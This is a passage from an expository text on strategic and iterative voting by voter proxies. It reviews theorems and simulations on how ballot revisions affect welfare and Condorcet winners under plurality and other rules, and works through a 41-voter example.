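Near-ties become rarer as the number of voters $n$ grows, but each correction benefits more people, because the supporters of the other candidates split between A and B like a series of coin flips, whose typical imbalance grows with $\sqrt n$. The contribution of near-ties between three candidates vanishes in large electorates, because their probability falls in proportion to $1/n$ while the typical change in welfare grows more slowly than $n$.

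The constant is small. For three candidates and utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the steps of the proof give a total gain of about 0.34 points, averaged over all elections. With 10,000 voters, only about 1.5% of elections have exactly two potential winners. The winner changes in half of these, and total welfare then rises by an average of about 46 points out of a possible 20,000. The average gain per voter is therefore about 0.00003 points. With 100 voters, the total gain is about the same, so each voter gains about 0.003 points.

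Kavner and Xia also simulated elections with four candidates and between 100 and 1,000 voters, generating ten million random electorates for each size. The results were consistent with the theorem, but the average gain stayed close to zero because in many elections no proxy had a reason to revise its report.

### Electorates that are less random

In *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, Kavner and Xia (2024) acknowledge that the assumption that voters choose their rankings uniformly at random is widely considered implausible. They also examine a different family of electorates with three candidates. Each voter ranks A>B>C with probability $\pi_1$ and B>C>A with the same probability, where $\pi_1$ is between 1/3 and 1/2. The remaining voters rank C first and are equally likely to rank A or B second. Nobody ranks A>C>B or B>A>C.

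The effect of strategy then depends on whether the number of voters is odd or even:

| Number of voters | Share ranking A>B>C (and the same share B>C>A) | Expected effect of revising on total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Any share from 1/3 to 1/2 | A gain of constant size |
| Even | Below 0.4 | A gain of constant size |
| Even | Above 0.4 | A loss of constant size |
| Even | Exactly 0.4 | Shrinks towards zero |

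This odd pattern arises because B is much better than A for the group. A's supporters all rank B second, while B's supporters all rank A last. Replacing A with B therefore raises welfare a great deal, and the reverse lowers it by about as much. The two changes happen about equally often, so their effects almost cancel out.

The remaining effect depends partly on elections in which C's supporters split evenly between A and B, which leaves the honest winner in place. With an even number of voters, this can happen only when A and B are exactly tied, so A stays. With an odd number, it can happen only when B is one vote ahead, so B stays. In the even case, the harm from keeping A outweighs the usual benefit of the two-way comparison if C has less than a fifth of the first choices. The average benefit is therefore fragile, since it can depend on whether the number of voters is even.

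In a second result from the same paper, the expected effect of revising shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows if one candidate is more likely than every other to be a voter's first choice. Suppose an organiser samples voters from a large population with the same proportions as the 41-voter election. A and B come close enough for one vote to change the winner in about one in eight elections with 41 voters, but in only about one in 40,000 with 4,100 voters.

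Kavner and Xia note that their assumptions limit how well the results apply to real elections. They suggest testing the predictions on people whose preferences fall on either side of the 0.4 threshold.

### How revisions help the Condorcet winner

Total welfare depends on the utilities assigned to each rank. One can avoid choosing utilities by measuring how often the Condorcet winner is elected when there is one. In *On Iterative Voting Outcomes in Plurality Elections*, Mousseau, Surugue and colleagues prove that revising ballots one at a time raises this share under two standard models of random preferences, if there are sufficiently more voters than candidates. They weight every sequence of revisions equally, so the result doesn't depend on a particular rule for choosing who moves next. An earlier simulation by Grandi and others suggested the same effect.

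With three candidates, revisions cannot unseat a Condorcet winner who won the honest vote. Her supporters have no reason to switch, so the first switch moves a vote from one of the other two candidates to the other. The candidate who loses a vote is then out of contention, which leaves two potential winners, and the Condorcet winner beats the other one in a two-way vote.

With more candidates, revisions can make a Condorcet winner who won the honest vote lose, but only if at least three candidates are potential winners. Revisions can elect a Condorcet winner who lost the honest vote when only two candidates are potential winners. In large electorates, near-ties between three or more candidates are so much rarer than near-ties between two that the improvements outweigh the losses.

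Mousseau and colleagues also state that a candidate who would lose every two-way vote can never be the final winner. This is true only if at least one voter revises their ballot. If C's nine supporters in the 41-voter election ranked B second instead of A, A would lose both two-way votes by 24 to 17. She would still win the honest plurality count by two votes, and no proxy that opposed her could change the result alone.

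Honest reports are often stable in this way. If every division of first-choice votes among three candidates is equally likely, Mousseau and colleagues show that no proxy has a reason to change its report in at least 68% of elections with ten voters and 82% with 20. Their formula gives 91% for 41 voters. If voters' rankings are independent and random, the race is usually closer, and their lower bound doesn't pass 50% until there are 137 voters.

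When proxies do have a reason to move, the order of turns can decide who wins. In one election with five voters and four candidates, any of the four can win, but this seems to be rare. Mousseau and colleagues generated 1,000 elections with unstable honest ballots for each combination of three to five candidates and various numbers of voters from 5 to 15. On average, fewer than 1.6 candidates could win. In most elections only one could, and in about a fifth two could.

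An organiser might want to know in advance whether the order of turns could affect the result. The organiser can quickly check whether a given candidate wins under every order, but deciding whether a candidate wins under at least one order is NP-complete. If the candidate passes the first check, the organiser can announce that the order doesn't matter, but otherwise may be unable to say which other candidates could have won.

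### Cautious voters in simulated and real elections

The gains above are small because proxies revise only when one vote can change the winner. Proxies that allow for a margin of error revise more often. Meir and colleagues simulated the cautious plurality voters described earlier, who allow for an error of up to $r$ votes in the published tally. The simulations covered 108 combinations of electorate size, number of candidates and model of preferences. The models included completely random rankings, single-peaked preferences and voters with noisy impressions of which candidate is best. For each combination, they generated 200 elections and ran each 100 times, varying the order in which voters took turns.

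As $r$ rose from 0 to 15, the number of strategic changes first increased and then fell, because voters with very precise or very poor information tend to stay honest. The quality of the winner followed the same pattern. At or near the value of $r$ that produced the most strategic changes, voters elected the Condorcet winner more often and total welfare was higher. In the model with a truly best candidate, that candidate also won more often. The value of $r$ that produced the most changes was usually zero for ten voters and higher for larger electorates.

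However, strategy generally didn't make the winner agree more often with the honest Maximin winner. In models where voters tend to have similar rankings, it generally didn't bring the result closer to the honest Borda winner either.

Meir and colleagues also used real preferences, including three datasets from German pre-election polls, each with 100 voters and three candidates. In all three, nearly all supporters of the third candidate moved to one of the leaders. The winner stayed the same in two datasets, and in the other the Condorcet winner replaced the plurality winner. They then examined 225 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Most had a clear winner, so few voters changed their ballots. In the few cases where the winner changed, the new winner was usually the Condorcet winner.

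This supports the optimistic view better than the theorems about random rankings do, because the improvement appears under many kinds of preferences. But three polls are a small sample, and real data mostly confirm that strategy often changes nothing.

### Voting rules with less room for improvement

Plurality is easy to improve on because, even when everyone votes honestly, it ignores most of what voters want. Koolyk and colleagues tested six other rules on 10,000 elections with four candidates and random rankings, letting voters revise their ballots one at a time. In the results below, which are for 25 voters, the Borda score is the winner's total on the honest rankings, and a Condorcet winner existed in 8,413 of the elections.

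| Rule | Change in the winner's average Borda score | Condorcet winner elected by honest ballots | Condorcet winner elected after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucklin | +2.19% | 4,461 | about 5,800 |
| Instant-runoff | +0.32% | 7,795 | about 8,300 |
| Copeland | −0.10% | 8,413 | about 8,100 |
| Second-order Copeland | −0.17% | 8,413 | about 8,100 |
| Maximin | −0.34% | 8,413 | about 8,200 |
| Ranked pairs | −0.35% | 8,413 | about 8,200 |

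The last four rules always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and everybody votes honestly. Strategic voting can therefore only make them elect that candidate less often, and it did so slightly. Bucklin and instant-runoff sometimes fail to elect the Condorcet winner even when everybody is honest, and voters corrected many of those failures when they revised their ballots.

In a later study, Koolyk and colleagues looked at elections with ten voters, counting only those in which at least one voter revised their ballot. Instant-runoff again produced winners with higher Borda scores, and the improvement was about twice as large when preferences were single-peaked. Bucklin's improvement was much smaller than instant-runoff's, whereas in the table it was larger. Under Maximin, the winner's score fell more often than it rose. Under Copeland, the honest winner usually still won.

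An organiser who expects strategic proxies therefore has less reason to avoid plurality or instant-runoff than the honest results suggest. But this doesn't make plurality the better rule. In elections with 25 voters and a Condorcet winner, the rules designed to elect that winner still did so about 96% of the time or more after revisions, compared with about 69% for Bucklin.

### How strategic votes reveal strength of preference

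A proxy's decision to abandon a voter's favourite can show how strongly she prefers that candidate, which her ranking alone doesn't. Her proxy gives up little by switching if she likes her second choice almost as much as her first, but it will switch less readily if she strongly prefers her first. Lehtinen (2015), in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory*, argues that broadly supported candidates therefore gain more strategic votes than candidates with devoted supporters and many opponents.

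*The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen, 2008) tested this with simulated three-candidate elections, each with 2,001 voters. The voters received a noisy signal of the candidates' vote shares under honest voting. They used Lorrie Cranor's method for declared-strategy voting to estimate the chance of each possible tie, then chose the ballot with the highest expected utility. Lehtinen ran 2,000 elections for each combination of assumptions and counted how often the candidate with the highest total utility won.

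Strategic voting under plurality raised this share from about 35% to as much as 95%, according to a summary in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022). The gains were largest when voters' intensity of preference was related to their rankings. In some simulations, voters who ranked candidate x second liked x nearly as much as their favourite, while those who ranked y second liked y much less. This makes x the best choice for the group, but honest plurality ballots record only first choices, so honest voting would elect x only about a third of the time, as a random draw would.

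Lehtinen found that strategic voting also improves the outcome under the Borda count (*The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, 2007). Under approval voting, the best candidate usually won whether or not voters were strategic, because even honest voters can express some of the intensity of their preferences.

These gains are far larger than those in Kavner and Xia's theorem, partly because Lehtinen's voters act on estimated chances instead of waiting until one vote is certain to matter. But the simulated races are very close. Every ranking is equally likely, so with 2,001 voters each candidate typically gets within about one percentage point of a third of the first choices. All three look like serious contenders, and a popular second choice can easily attract strategic votes. Lehtinen acknowledges that these elections are closer than most real ones.

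The voters also assume that everybody else votes honestly, and they respond only once. Proxies would probably respond to one another, and the simulations don't show where that would lead. Whether strategic voting improves the outcome also depends on how the outcome is measured. In a separate series of Lehtinen's simulations, strategic voting made the election of the Condorcet winner less likely. A method that responds to intensity will sometimes elect a candidate whom a minority strongly prefers instead of one whom a narrow majority mildly prefers.

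### When only some users have good proxies

In the theorems and simulations so far, every voter can act strategically. In practice, some users may have better proxies than others, and some may have none. Ianovski and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which one voter knows all the other ballots and manipulates optimally while everyone else votes honestly. They tested 15 rules that give points by rank, mostly with ten voters and between 3 and 100 candidates, and generated 10,000 elections for each combination of assumptions.

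The lone manipulator usually lowered total welfare. The largest losses occurred under rules that heavily penalise a low ranking, because one voter can badly hurt a strong rival by ranking it low. Losses under Borda were noticeably smaller. Plurality was one of the few rules under which welfare consistently rose, but it still ranked last overall. When preferences depended on distance, the best rule gave one point to each candidate in the top half of a ballot. Central candidates collected so many points that the manipulator could do little except choose among them.

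Other work summarised by Ianovski and colleagues suggests that strategic voting by only one side can be worse than everyone voting honestly or everyone voting strategically. Chen and Yang modelled a primary in which members of party B may help to choose party A's candidate. If only B's voters are strategic, they nominate an extremist who will lose the general election, and welfare is lowest. If A's voters are strategic too, they respond by backing a moderate, and welfare is highest.

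Manipulation can do little damage. Lu and colleagues simulated a group of manipulators under the Borda count, using election data from Dublin West. The group often had a high chance of changing the winner, but the other voters never lost more than 5% of their welfare. Manipulation is most likely to succeed when it favors a candidate who already has broad support.

The 41-voter election shows the same contrast under the Borda count. If only A's supporters have capable proxies, eight of those proxies can elect A by ranking C last, which raises the voters' total distance along the road to the winner from 158 to 186 kilometres. If C's nine supporters also have capable proxies, their proxies can prevent this by ranking A last from the start, and C wins.

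Unequal access also undermines the mechanism behind Kavner and Xia's theorem. Take the closer race from the section on convergence, where A and B have 16 supporters each and C has nine, of whom five prefer B to A and four prefer A to B. If all nine have proxies, B wins by 21 votes to 20. Suppose instead that two of the five have no proxy and vote for C. The other seven proxies take turns switching as before, but the voters who prefer B have fewer proxies left to switch. A and B finish with 19 votes each and A wins the tie, although 21 of the 41 voters prefer B. The process still stops at an equilibrium for the voters who have proxies, but it no longer elects the winner of the two-way vote.

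Differences in how cautious proxies are seem less harmful than differences in who has one. Meir and colleagues repeated some of their simulations with voters whose margins of error varied widely, and the winners were generally about as good as when everyone used the most active margin. However, in the model with one truly best candidate, the mixed population chose her less often. All of these voters were strategic, so the result doesn't cover users who have no proxy.

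### Why C still loses the 41-voter election

A wins the 41-voter plurality election whether the proxies have truth bias or vote like the trembling-hand voters in *Trembling toward Duverger*, even though C is the Condorcet winner and has the shortest total distance on the road.

The average-case results don't contradict this. Revisions lead to a good choice between candidates who are almost tied for first place, but C is eight votes behind A. Even if two of A's supporters stayed home, leaving A and B tied at 15 votes, the contest would still be between A and B. C's supporters prefer A to B, so A would win.

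Proxies that estimate the chance of each tie, as Lehtinen's voters do, wouldn't elect C either. B leads C by about 15 percentage points in the honest count, while even the noisiest signals in Lehtinen's simulations are typically off by only 1.3 points, so all the proxies would conclude that a tie between A and B is more likely than a tie involving C. Under Cranor's formula, no supporter of A or B would vote for C, however much she likes C, so C would get at most nine votes.

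C can win if a few more voters rank her first. Suppose 14 voters rank A>C>B, 13 rank B>C>A and 14 rank C>A>B. A wins the honest count on a tie-break, but C now needs only one more vote. The first B supporter's proxy to get a turn switches to C, who wins 15–14, and no other proxy can then get its voter a better result.
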